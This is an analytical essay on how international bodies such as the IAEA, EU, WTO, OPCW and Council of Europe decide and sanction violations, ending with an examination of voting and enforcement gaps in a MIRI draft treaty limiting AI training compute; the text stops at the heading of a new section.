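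On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully with inspectors investigating undeclared nuclear material. DW reported 19 votes in favour and 3 against, from Russia, China and Burkina Faso. Eleven members abstained and two did not vote. SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) names those two as Paraguay and Venezuela.

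Iran had no seat on the Board, so an exclusion rule would have been irrelevant. Its allies were also far from able to block the finding, since the resolution would still have passed by 19 to 14 if all 11 abstaining members had voted no. But 19 is just over half of the 35 members, and Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, argued that the resolution lacked "wide and convincing support" (TASS, *IAEA Board of Governors passes anti-Iranian revolution*). Iran responded to the resolution by announcing a new uranium enrichment site, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

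The Statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the Board did not do so for almost 15 months. On 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with 8 abstentions and one member unable to vote because it owed money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) describes new penalties as unlikely because Russia and China, which had only two of the Board's 35 votes, can veto them in the Security Council.

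The Board itself can cut off the IAEA's technical assistance and demand the return of materials supplied through the agency. It can also recommend that the General Conference, where all members sit, suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. These penalties avoid the veto, but they would probably do little harm to a country that already enriches its own uranium.

### Withholding EU funds from Hungary

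By December 2022, the Article 7 case against Hungary had been open for more than four years without a vote, while the EU's budget conditionality procedure took less than eight months. That procedure covers only breaches of the rule of law that threaten the sound management of EU money, as eucrim's *Council Adopted Historic Decision on Budget Protection vis-à-vis Hungary* explains. According to a presentation by the Council of the EU, the Commission investigates, gives the government several chances to respond and proposes a penalty, which the Council can adopt by qualified majority.

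The Commission notified Hungary on 27 April 2022, and the Council adopted the penalty on 15 December. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) contains no vote count. Hungary kept its vote but could not block the decision with it. Hungary and Poland together had only about a tenth of the population, far short of the 35% needed to block on population grounds. Poland obtained more time for the written vote, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council could adopt on Thursday 15 December decision*, but this delayed the result by less than a day.

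The Council withheld €6.3 billion, 55% of the money committed to the programmes concerned. This was €1.2 billion less than the Commission had proposed, as Freund (2022) noted in *Breakthrough in the rule of law conditionality procedure against Hungary*. The reduction was part of a wider bargain in which governments linked the decision to three other subjects, according to Agence Europe's *"Megadeal" in the Council on the protection of the EU's financial interests*. Two of these, an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, needed Hungary's agreement.

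IEU Monitoring (2022) reported that Hungary had also promised reforms during the procedure, so its vetoes may not have been the reason for the smaller penalty. The penalty the Council imposed was still substantial, and neither Hungary nor Poland could stop it. Wigler judged conditionality the EU's most effective tool for defending the rule of law, though not sufficient by itself.

### Reverse consensus at the WTO

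Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, members adopted rulings by ordinary consensus, so the losing state could block a ruling against itself. When governments created the WTO in 1995, they reversed the rule. The procedure in the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* works as follows:

1. A state that thinks another has broken trade rules asks it for talks. If they have not settled the dispute after 60 days, the complaining state can request a panel, normally of three experts.
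2. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit. The accused state can block it once. At the next meeting where the request is on the agenda, the panel goes ahead unless members decide by consensus not to create it.
3. The panel hears both sides and issues a report. Members must adopt the report within 60 days unless they reject it by consensus or one of the two sides appeals.
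4. Three judges from the seven-member Appellate Body hear the appeal, which can concern only questions of law. Members must adopt their report within 30 days unless there is a consensus against it.
5. If the losing state does not comply within a reasonable time and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the complaining state can ask to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs. Members must allow this unless they refuse by consensus. The retaliation cannot exceed the harm, and an arbitrator settles any dispute about the amount.

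To block a ruling against it, the accused state would have to persuade every other member present, including the complaining state. The complaining state can therefore defeat the attempt alone, even if every other government sides with the accused state.

On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request, the United States cannot block it alone.

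Reverse voting can also use a lower threshold than consensus. Suppose 19 states are eligible to vote on a penalty against a twentieth. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, the penalty needs 13 votes, so seven allies can block it. If the penalty instead takes effect unless two thirds vote to stop it, the accused state needs 13 allies to block it. Those allies must also vote openly against the penalty, since abstentions don't count toward the 13 votes.

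The Security Council used a reverse vote in its 2015 resolution endorsing the nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, but Iran's allies could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

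### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

WTO members still appoint Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus, so one objection is enough to keep a seat empty, even though the rules require members to fill vacancies "as they arise".

The United States has blocked every appointment of WTO appeals judges since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. Judges serve four-year terms and members can reappoint them only once, so seats emptied as terms ended. By 11 December 2019, there were fewer than the three judges needed to hear a case. Since then, the WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal, as the EU complained in EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026).

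Now that the Appellate Body has no judges, losing states again have the veto that reverse consensus took from them. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and appeals now stay pending indefinitely. The United States has used this veto itself. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time on 24 February 2026 and, at about the same time, appealed to the Appellate Body against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits.

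American officials argue the judges exceeded their powers. In 2018 the Trump administration said rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China, according to SpaceWar's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018). In 2026 the United States told other WTO members it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating rights or obligations that members had never agreed to.

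Reverse consensus does have the real weakness this complaint describes. When a losing state could refuse a ruling, judges had reason to avoid decisions that governments would find intolerable. Reverse consensus removed that check. Only members could adopt official interpretations of the agreements, but *Arrested Norm Development* notes that they never did, even when rulings were highly controversial. Still, blocking every appointment is a crude remedy, because it also prevents appeals in disputes that don't involve the United States.

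In November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but a state that prefers an empty court need not join. Excluding accused states from votes on their own cases would not help either, because an appointment is not a decision about a violation and there is no accused state to exclude.

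### Does blocking move elsewhere?

The Appellate Body's history suggests that a state that cannot block a ruling will look for something else the system needs and block that. In 2020, Hungary and Poland could not stop the EU from adopting the conditionality rules, which needed only a qualified majority, so they held up the seven-year budget, which needed unanimity. The other governments kept the rules but agreed to delay applying them. Nguyen told Kiorri that governments use vetoes as leverage "for unrelated goals", including the release of EU funds.

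The OPCW is a counterexample. Its members also decide on the budget by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The Trench notes that some states apparently voted against the budget because it included money for the new investigation team. They lost, whereas Russia could hold up the OSCE's budget for years. Members had also made it harder to keep Syria off the agenda by deciding in the Executive Council in 2016 to discuss its chemical weapons at every regular session until the Council determined that none of the programme remained. EU ministers, by contrast, could leave Article 7 findings off their agenda indefinitely.

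States blocked the OPCW where they still could. Its 2018 review conference ended without a final report, partly because members could not agree on what to say about Syria. This was embarrassing but did not stop the investigators.

Members can also block a decision by staying away, if that leaves the meeting without a quorum, the minimum attendance for it to be valid. The IAEA's Board needs 24 of its 35 members, or two thirds, so 12 absences could prevent a vote. In June 2025 the 14 members that opposed the finding or abstained could have done this, although they could not have won the vote. In September 2026 the 23 members that supported reporting Iran were one short of a quorum by themselves. The OPCW's Conference needs 97 of its 193 members, so the 87 that voted to suspend Syria would also have fallen short by themselves.

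No group used this tactic in any of these votes. Many abstaining governments probably wanted to avoid taking sides, and an organized walkout would have meant taking a side in public. A quorum is therefore a weaker obstacle than an appointment, which one determined government can block for years. But every necessary decision has to be counted, because blocking the easiest one is enough to block the whole procedure. In Iran's case, defeating the finding would have taken 18 votes against it if everyone had voted, preventing the meeting would have taken 12 absences, and blocking new UN sanctions takes one veto.

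### The case against majority rule

Outvoted states can reasonably question how much a majority proves, since the 87 states that voted to suspend Syria were 45% of the OPCW's members. The Trench emphasizes that supporters outnumbered opponents in every region, but only 11 of the 52 African members voted in favour, while 16 abstained and 24 were absent or had not registered. It warns that if these votes come to look like a contest between East and West, countries in the Global South may stop taking part, which would damage the legitimacy of the results.

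Russia and China object to the voting itself. China complained in its *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) that some states had "forcibly pushed" through the 2018 decision on investigators. According to a United Nations summary, Russia's representative told the Security Council that suspending Syria violated the Convention and the OPCW's long practice of consensus, and had damaged the organization's credibility.

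The legal part of this objection is weak. Under the Convention, members should first seek consensus. If they can't reach it, the chair must delay the vote for 24 hours while they keep trying, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. Russia, China and Syria accepted that procedure when they joined. The later consensus on restoring Syria's rights suggests that the divisive votes had not made agreement impossible.

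The doubt about impartiality is harder to dismiss, because majority rule lets accusers vote and gives them a reason to recruit supporters. The United States sponsored the September 2026 resolution against Iran while the two countries were at war. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" and said that the fighting had made inspections impossible. His objection does not answer the 2025 finding, which concerned years of poor cooperation before the war, but it does show why a majority's verdict is more credible when independent inspectors have established the facts first, as they had for Syria and Iran.

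A government that expects to be outvoted may also refuse to join a treaty that uses majority voting, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan. Russia, China and the United States did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which two thirds of the voting members can suspend any member's rights. But they risked fairly little, since losing the right to vote in the OPCW is a mild penalty. The gravest cases go to the UN, where binding sanctions need approval from the Security Council, in which all three countries have a veto.

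## Does exclusion change a state's conduct or drive it out?

Yugoslavia ended the observer missions on its territory after losing its CSCE seat, and Syria cooperated fully with the OPCW only under a new government. Two cases are too few to show how states usually respond to exclusion. Political scientists have compiled records of suspensions across hundreds of organizations, but more than half of the suspensions followed coups, rigged elections or repression, so they are only indirect evidence of how states respond to exclusion under security agreements.

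### Which violators lose their rights

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, searched news reports and archives for exits from 534 organizations since 1914. They found 488, about 80% of them withdrawals and the rest suspensions. Suspension is therefore rare, and some organizations hardly use it. Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Incidences of Membership Suspension*, counted ten suspensions by the African Union and its predecessor between 1991 and 2014, two by the Arab League, one by the Organization of American States and none by the EU.

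Organizations suspend few violators. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014), which used data on coups, electoral fraud and similar violations from 1980 to 2007, found that organizations more often suspended weak states, repeat offenders and governments whose violations were especially serious. A weak state has more to lose from suspension, and the organization loses less money by suspending it. Allies of the United States also appeared to escape suspension more often, but this result was not statistically significant.

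*Credible Commitments?*, a later study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas covering 1980 to 2010, found that members protected geopolitically important states from suspension, particularly those with large oil reserves. Voting rules and the number of members also mattered because both could create more opportunities to block a suspension. This fits the difference between the OPCW, where a majority suspended Syria over Russia's objection, and the OSCE, where Belarus alone could protect Russia.

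International organizations restricted Russia's participation in 2022 despite its oil and its permanent seat on the Security Council. In *Outcasting the Aggressor*, Buscemi (2022) listed the restrictions imposed in the four months after the invasion of Ukraine, which ranged from loss of observer status to expulsion, and noted that they contradict the finding about oil. One exception does not overturn a 30-year average, but it suggests that members will act against a powerful state if the violation is grave enough and no ally can block them.

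### What happens after a suspension

*The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a draft paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), provides the most direct evidence on results. It compares countries' political risk ratings, which investors use, in years with and without a suspension. Suspension was associated with a rating 2.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. The damage was concentrated in poorer states and in regimes between democracy and autocracy, so rich or firmly authoritarian states apparently have little to fear from investors if they are suspended.

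Suspended states were also more likely to face later sanctions from the UN Security Council and others. The draft suggests that suspension by a state's own chosen partners makes it easier for outsiders to act. One of its examples, the 1998 UN sanctions on Yugoslavia that followed the CSCE's suspension, is weak because the Security Council had already imposed sanctions in May 1992, before the suspension began.

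The draft found no sign that suspension made governments reform. Suspended states did not become more democratic, hold elections sooner or have less civil war, and their human rights records were worse, probably because conditions kept deteriorating after the original violation. No comprehensive data existed on smaller concessions, such as a promise to revise the constitution. Guinea made some of these after West African states suspended it over a coup in 2021, but was still suspended when the draft appeared in January 2024.

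Many suspended states eventually return, but readmission is a poor measure of reform. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria in 1995, when it was under military rule, and readmitted it in 1999 after civilians returned to power. It readmitted Pakistan in 2004 but suspended it again three years later. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023 without significant political change there. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that about half of states rejoin after withdrawing voluntarily, but this does not show how often suspension succeeds.

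Some governments leave rather than change their conduct. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger withdrew from the Economic Community of West African States after it suspended them over coups, and formed an alliance of their own. Greece's military government left the Council of Europe in 1969 before the other members could vote to suspend it, which let it present its exit as its own choice. Greece rejoined in 1974 after that government fell.

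### The selection problem

These results are hard to interpret because members choose whom to suspend. A coup frightens investors whether or not anyone suspends the country. If members mostly suspend weak and isolated states, a low rating afterwards may reflect the weakness that made suspension easy. A lack of reform may mean that members suspended governments that were already determined to stay in power.

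Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tried to correct for this in their 2024 draft by controlling for coups, wars and other violations. In some tests, they also first estimated which states were likely to commit violations, then compared suspended violators with the rest. The fall in overall risk ratings remained, but a separate fall in investment ratings was no longer statistically significant.

This method accounts for differences between violators and other states better than it accounts for how members choose which violators to suspend. The test for domestic reform is also limited because it compares countries with one another rather than comparing each country with its own past. It is reasonable to conclude that suspension rarely produces dramatic reform, but the data cannot rule out a modest effect.

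Data on suspensions also leave out some of the most informative cases. They exclude governments that back down when others threaten to suspend them, so they may underestimate how effective the threat is. Governments that leave before the vote are counted as withdrawals, so the data may also underestimate how often the threat drives states out.

### Russia's lost votes in the Council of Europe

Russia has been both partially and fully excluded from the Council of Europe, so the two measures can be compared for the same state. The Council has a Committee of Ministers, which represents governments, and a Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. The Council's member states are also parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, under which individuals can bring complaints against governments to the European Court of Human Rights.

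In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights and some other rights. Russia kept its place in the Committee of Ministers and remained subject to the European Court of Human Rights. The penalty was mild, but the Assembly elects the Court's judges and the Council's secretary general, so Russia lost its vote in those elections.

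Russia responded by sending no delegation to the Assembly from 2016 and paying no dues from July 2017. Glas (2019), a scholar of European law, expected its debt to reach €90 million by the end of 2019. Russia also questioned whether the Court's judgments bound it, since it had not helped elect most of the judges, although it had itself stayed away from the Assembly for three years. It threatened to leave the Council if it could not take part in electing a new secretary general in June 2019.

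France and Germany arranged a settlement. In May the Committee of Ministers declared that every member was entitled to take part in both bodies, and reminded members of their duty to pay. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe then adopted *Strengthening the decision-making process of the Parliamentary Assembly concerning credentials and voting* (2019), which changed its rules so that it could no longer use a challenge to a delegation's credentials to suspend that delegation's members' rights to vote, speak or be represented.

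The next day, 26 June, the Assembly readmitted the Russian delegation with full rights by 116 votes to 62, with 15 abstentions. Its resolution, *Challenge, on substantive grounds, of the still unratified credentials* (2019), called on Russia "in return" to meet the Assembly's earlier demands, pay what it owed and release 24 captured Ukrainian sailors. But Russia already had its votes back, and the Assembly had just given up its power to remove them in the same way.

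Glas wrote that "Russia has won" and doubted that the Assembly would have yielded to a state that paid less, noting that a third of the members contributed too little to pay for one judge and two staff. The Assembly's defenders could reply that about 145 million people in Russia would lose access to the Court if Russia left. That concern was serious, but it gave Russia a bargaining advantage unrelated to its conduct in Ukraine.

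It is hard to know whether Russia would have carried out its threat. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international organizations. But that 90% includes threats that worked. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and stayed. Russia likewise had no reason to leave the Council of Europe once the Assembly had restored its votes.

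### Russia's removal in 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion, the Council suspended Russia from both the Committee of Ministers and the Assembly. Russia announced its withdrawal on 15 March, and the Council expelled it the next day. Russia had previously stayed for years after losing only its Assembly votes.

Suspension was probably not the only reason Russia left. Russia was by then at war and expected to be expelled, and membership kept bringing judgments against its government. The 2024 draft contrasts this with the WTO, which the Russian foreign ministry listed in May 2022 among the organizations Russia might leave. Russia stayed, apparently because it benefited from membership. An excluded state's decision to leave seems to depend more on what it would lose than on how insulted it feels.

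Russia's departure did not immediately end the Court's jurisdiction over it. The Court froze about 17,000 Russian cases on 16 March 2022. It could resume them a week later, after the Committee of Ministers confirmed that the Convention would bind Russia for another six months, according to Agence Europe's *Russia will only cease to be under jurisdiction of European Court* (2022). People could therefore complain to the Court about violations Russia committed up to 16 September 2022, which covered almost the first seven months of the full-scale war, but not about anything it did after that date.

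When the Convention ceased to apply to Russia, 17,450 applications against it were pending, and it had not fully implemented 2,129 judgments and decisions, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). The Court could still rule on the pending cases, and Russia remained legally obliged to comply. But Agence Europe's *Russia is no longer State Party to European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) reported that in June the Russian parliament had passed a law allowing the government to ignore judgments made after 15 March. An applicant who won could obtain a public finding that Russia had violated the Convention, but had little prospect of compensation or a change in the law.

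Human rights organizations seldom expel members, partly out of concern for people who bring cases against those states. Steininger (2021) found that the European, American and African systems could all suspend or expel states but had been reluctant to do so because of the effect on people living there. Russia's expulsion punished its government partly by taking away a court that Russian citizens used, although the government disliked that court.

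### Four effects of exclusion

Exclusion can pressure the accused state, let the other members decide, send a signal to other governments, and cut off access or monitoring. A measure may work well in one of these respects and badly in another.

Exclusion has the weakest record as a way to pressure a state into changing its conduct. This works only if the state values its membership more than the conduct the others want to stop, and Russia plainly valued Crimea more than its votes in the Assembly. The excluded state can also retaliate. Russia withheld money and Yugoslavia withheld permission for observers, and in both cases the organization probably suffered more than it had expected.

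Yugoslavia had been blocking the other CSCE members, so excluding it in May 1992 freed them to act. The Russian delegation, however, had no veto in the Assembly, so removing its votes gave the other parliamentarians hardly any new freedom, and the dispute that followed put the Council's budget at risk.

Excluding a state can send a useful signal even if that state ignores it. Buscemi describes a ceremonial side to these sanctions, in which members restate their community's principles and unite behind them. This effect is weaker if members appear to apply a double standard, and reversing the sanction can undo it. After the Assembly readmitted the Russian delegation, parliamentarians from Ukraine, Georgia, Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states declared that the Council was losing the trust of the people it was meant to protect. No one can measure how many governments a suspension deters,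 because there is no record of the violations that didn't happen.

The loss of access is easier to see. In 2019 the Assembly complained that Russia was not cooperating with its monitors, so even a partial penalty had coincided with a loss of information. After Russia was expelled, the Court could no longer hear complaints about new violations.

### Removing the vote but keeping the obligations

Organizations have many options between doing nothing and expelling a member.

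| Measure | What the state loses | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from its own case | Its vote on that case | Its seat, its other votes and all its obligations |
| Council of Europe Assembly, 2014 | Votes and some other rights in one body | Its place in the Committee of Ministers, its dues and the Court's jurisdiction |
| African Union suspension | Participation in the Union's activities | Its dues and its duty to follow binding decisions |
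| Council of Europe suspension, February 2022 | Representation in both main bodies | The Court's jurisdiction |
| Council of Europe expulsion, March 2022 | Membership | The Court's jurisdiction over acts up to 16 September 2022 |

A state has the least reason to retaliate if it is barred only from voting on its own case. Removing all its votes is harsher, but inspections can still take place, as they did after the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights. A state that also loses its seat cannot use meetings to negotiate over access, and it has less reason to stay.

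A state's obligations should not depend on its seat in the organization that supervises them. The European Court of Human Rights lost jurisdiction over new Russian conduct because a state that leaves the Council of Europe also leaves the European Convention on Human Rights. A treaty could put the duty to admit inspectors in a separate agreement that would remain in force if the state lost its vote or left the supervising council. It could also delay withdrawal. Most organizations already require six months to a year's notice, and inspectors could use that time to record what equipment or materials the departing state holds. Neither clause would physically stop a government from refusing inspectors, but the refusal would then be a further violation rather than a lawful consequence of leaving.

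The treaty also needs protection against withheld payments. A reserve fund, or a rule that the other members cover the missing share, would make it harder for a large contributor to regain its vote by refusing to pay. The treaty should also specify what the accused state must do to regain its rights, as the OPCW did for Syria. The Assembly, by contrast, penalized Russia over an annexation that Russia was very unlikely to reverse, and then restored its votes even though Russia had not reversed it.

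Other suspensions besides Yugoslavia's have had a disputed legal basis. Buscemi found that several organizations restricted Russia's rights in 2022 without clear authority in their own rules. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which coordinates marine research, suspended Russia even though its rules provide for suspension only for unpaid dues. A power to suspend a member completely arguably includes a power to suspend some of its rights, but a power to suspend at all is much harder to infer from a treaty that does not mention suspension.

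### The case for exclusion without reform

The best argument for exclusion is that it protects the other members' interests, including their interest in not being governed by a state that breaks their rules, whether or not that state changes its conduct. The Assembly arranged its June 2019 session so that the Russian delegation could vote for a new secretary general and two judges even if its credentials were later rejected. Keeping Russia out would have prevented Russian parliamentarians from helping to choose the judges who would hear complaints against their government, even though it would not have returned Crimea to Ukraine.

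Supporters can add that a penalty soon stops deterring states if nobody applies it, and that access to a defiant state may be less useful than it seems. Russia had left more than 2,000 judgments and decisions at least partly unimplemented before the Convention ceased to apply to it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also point out that states that leave usually disagree with the other members, so those that remain may find it easier to cooperate. Organizations generally survive withdrawals, although they are more likely to close if a founding member leaves.

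This is a strong argument for taking away a vote that the accused state is using to obstruct or distort decisions. It is a weaker argument for expulsion, because expelling a state that has already lost its vote gives the other members little additional freedom. Expulsion also does more harm when inspectors are still learning something, because a state that has stopped complying may still let them see enough to show what it is doing.

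## Who would decide on violations under the AI treaties drafted so far?

As of December 2026, no treaty in force both limits the development of advanced AI and lets other states punish a violator. Procedures for punishing violators of such a treaty exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed on smaller steps, but the reported terms include no body to judge whether either country has complied and no limit on building AI systems. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods and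 create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to limit how powerful AI systems can become. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May. An encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification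 does not count towards those three.

### Why the drafts limit computing power

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings that July.

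Developers create an AI model by training it, which means using specialized chips to repeatedly adjust the model's billions of numbers until it performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. Compute is an imperfect substitute that officials can estimate in advance and check afterwards. It is also hard to use in secret, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, Nvidia designs most of these chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML builds.

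The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low by current standards. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the main limit.

Parties would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At full speed, they would need about two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A violator that wanted to finish quickly would need a much larger cluster, which its electricity use or an informant might reveal.

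Some violations would be fairly easy to judge under these rules. Inspectors with the records can work out whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. But the agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. Deciding whether a research project would "materially advance toward" superintelligence takes much more judgment, and rival governments could disagree about it in good faith.

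### A council of two

Article III of the MIRI agreement creates an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council approves inspections, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and reviews training runs. The Council could admit other members later, but Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

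Article III requires the Council to make "proactive" decisions by consensus, but does not define the word. Each member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. If a finding of violation counts as reactive rather than proactive, the agreement has no voting rule for it. MIRI describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus", so the consensus rule is probably meant to cover these findings too. With two members, the gap hardly matters, because a majority would also require both votes.

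The other parties have no vote, although the Council can invite some of them to join its discussions and see sensitive information. If Council members accused France, for instance, France could not block a finding against itself.

Either Council member could also stop the system from working without defending an accused state. Council members must agree on the regular budget, which only they pay into, and on who heads the Technical Body. Russia used this kind of veto to hold up the OSCE's budget for years, and the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments.

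### From a concern to a finding

Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another:

1. Any party can raise a concern. It notifies the accused state, the Council and the head of the Technical Body. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself.
2. If this does not resolve the issue, the accuser can ask the Council to help adjudicate it. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.
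3. The Council provides any relevant information it has. It can ask the Technical Body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
4. If the Council determines that a violation occurred, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

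The Council therefore handles both findings of violation and sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for much of Article XI, divides these between two bodies.

Article XI sets deadlines for the accused state, but the agreement sets none for the Council's decision. Scher and colleagues hope the process will be fast enough that parties wait for a ruling before using force. But a Council member that wanted to protect the accused state could delay a ruling by asking for more documents and another technical session. EU ministers took advantage of a similar gap in Article 7 for years. Article XI also does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

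Inspections require consensus too. Once the Council calls for one, the inspected state must give access within 24 hours, but both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The Technical Body would help maintain lists of approved inspectors, which should reduce arguments about individuals, though a state determined to delay could presumably still refuse names.

The drafters modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not adopt its voting rule. Under Article IX, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused state takes part in that decision. The Convention thus combines reverse voting with an exclusion rule when evidence is most likely to disappear. The MIRI agreement instead lets either of its Council's members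 block inspections on their own territory.

### An accused superpower keeps its vote

Articles III and XI make no exception for a Council member that is accused. If either the United States or China accused the other of a secret training run, the accused state could refuse to approve an inspection, block the finding and block any penalty. MIRI suggests that the Council may act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but it could hardly be neutral when its two members are the accuser and the accused.

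An exclusion rule would not solve this problem. If China lost its vote on its own case, the United States would be the only voter left and could find China in violation by itself. Neither government would likely accept that. An exclusion rule needs voters other than the accuser and the accused, and a two-member council has none.

Under Article IV, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP cannot lawfully start unless inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing. A veto at this stage therefore favours caution, although after a suspected violation it favours the accused state. The Technical Body can also order a pause to an approved run if it sees worrying behaviour, but the country doing the training could veto that order if it were on the Council.

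Under Article II, if unauthorized AI development breaks the limits on training, the parties must assume that its aim is to create superintelligence. Like Baruch's rule on dangerous atomic plants, this means the Council doesn't have to argue about motives, but somebody still has to establish that the training run took place.

Agreements between two great powers normally lack an impartial judge. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which made each side responsible for checking the other. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. Leaving is the usual remedy for an accuser that cannot get a ruling. If one country left an AI agreement, both could resume the race it was supposed to stop.

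To discourage withdrawal, the MIRI agreement requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This would work well for a government leaving over a minor grievance, but one leaving to train a more powerful model would have little reason to give up its chips first.

### Acting without the Council

Article XII lets the parties bypass the veto. A party can take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if it has "credible evidence" that any state or group is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

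Article XII limits this power to necessary and proportionate actions, which should be a last resort. Outside emergencies, parties should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its reasons, identify its targets and explain what would make it stop. It may not use the threat of superintelligence as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression.

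The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalize a state that acted improperly. But if the United States or China had carried out the attack, that state could block an unfavourable finding. It would also already have decided for itself whether the evidence was credible. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant had the same weakness.

As a result, the United States would need China's consent for the Council to reprimand China, but could sabotage a Chinese data centre without it. Scher and colleagues argue that states will act against a mortal threat whatever a treaty says, so it is better to set out when force is acceptable and require states to justify using it. This is a reasonable argument for limiting force, but a less persuasive one for letting states use it without a ruling, because the evidence would often come from secret intelligence that the other parties could not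 check. A nuclear power would also find it hard to keep the promise not to retaliate after an attack on its territory.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training an AI model is not obviously an armed attack, even if the model would be extremely dangerous.

### A council of fifteen

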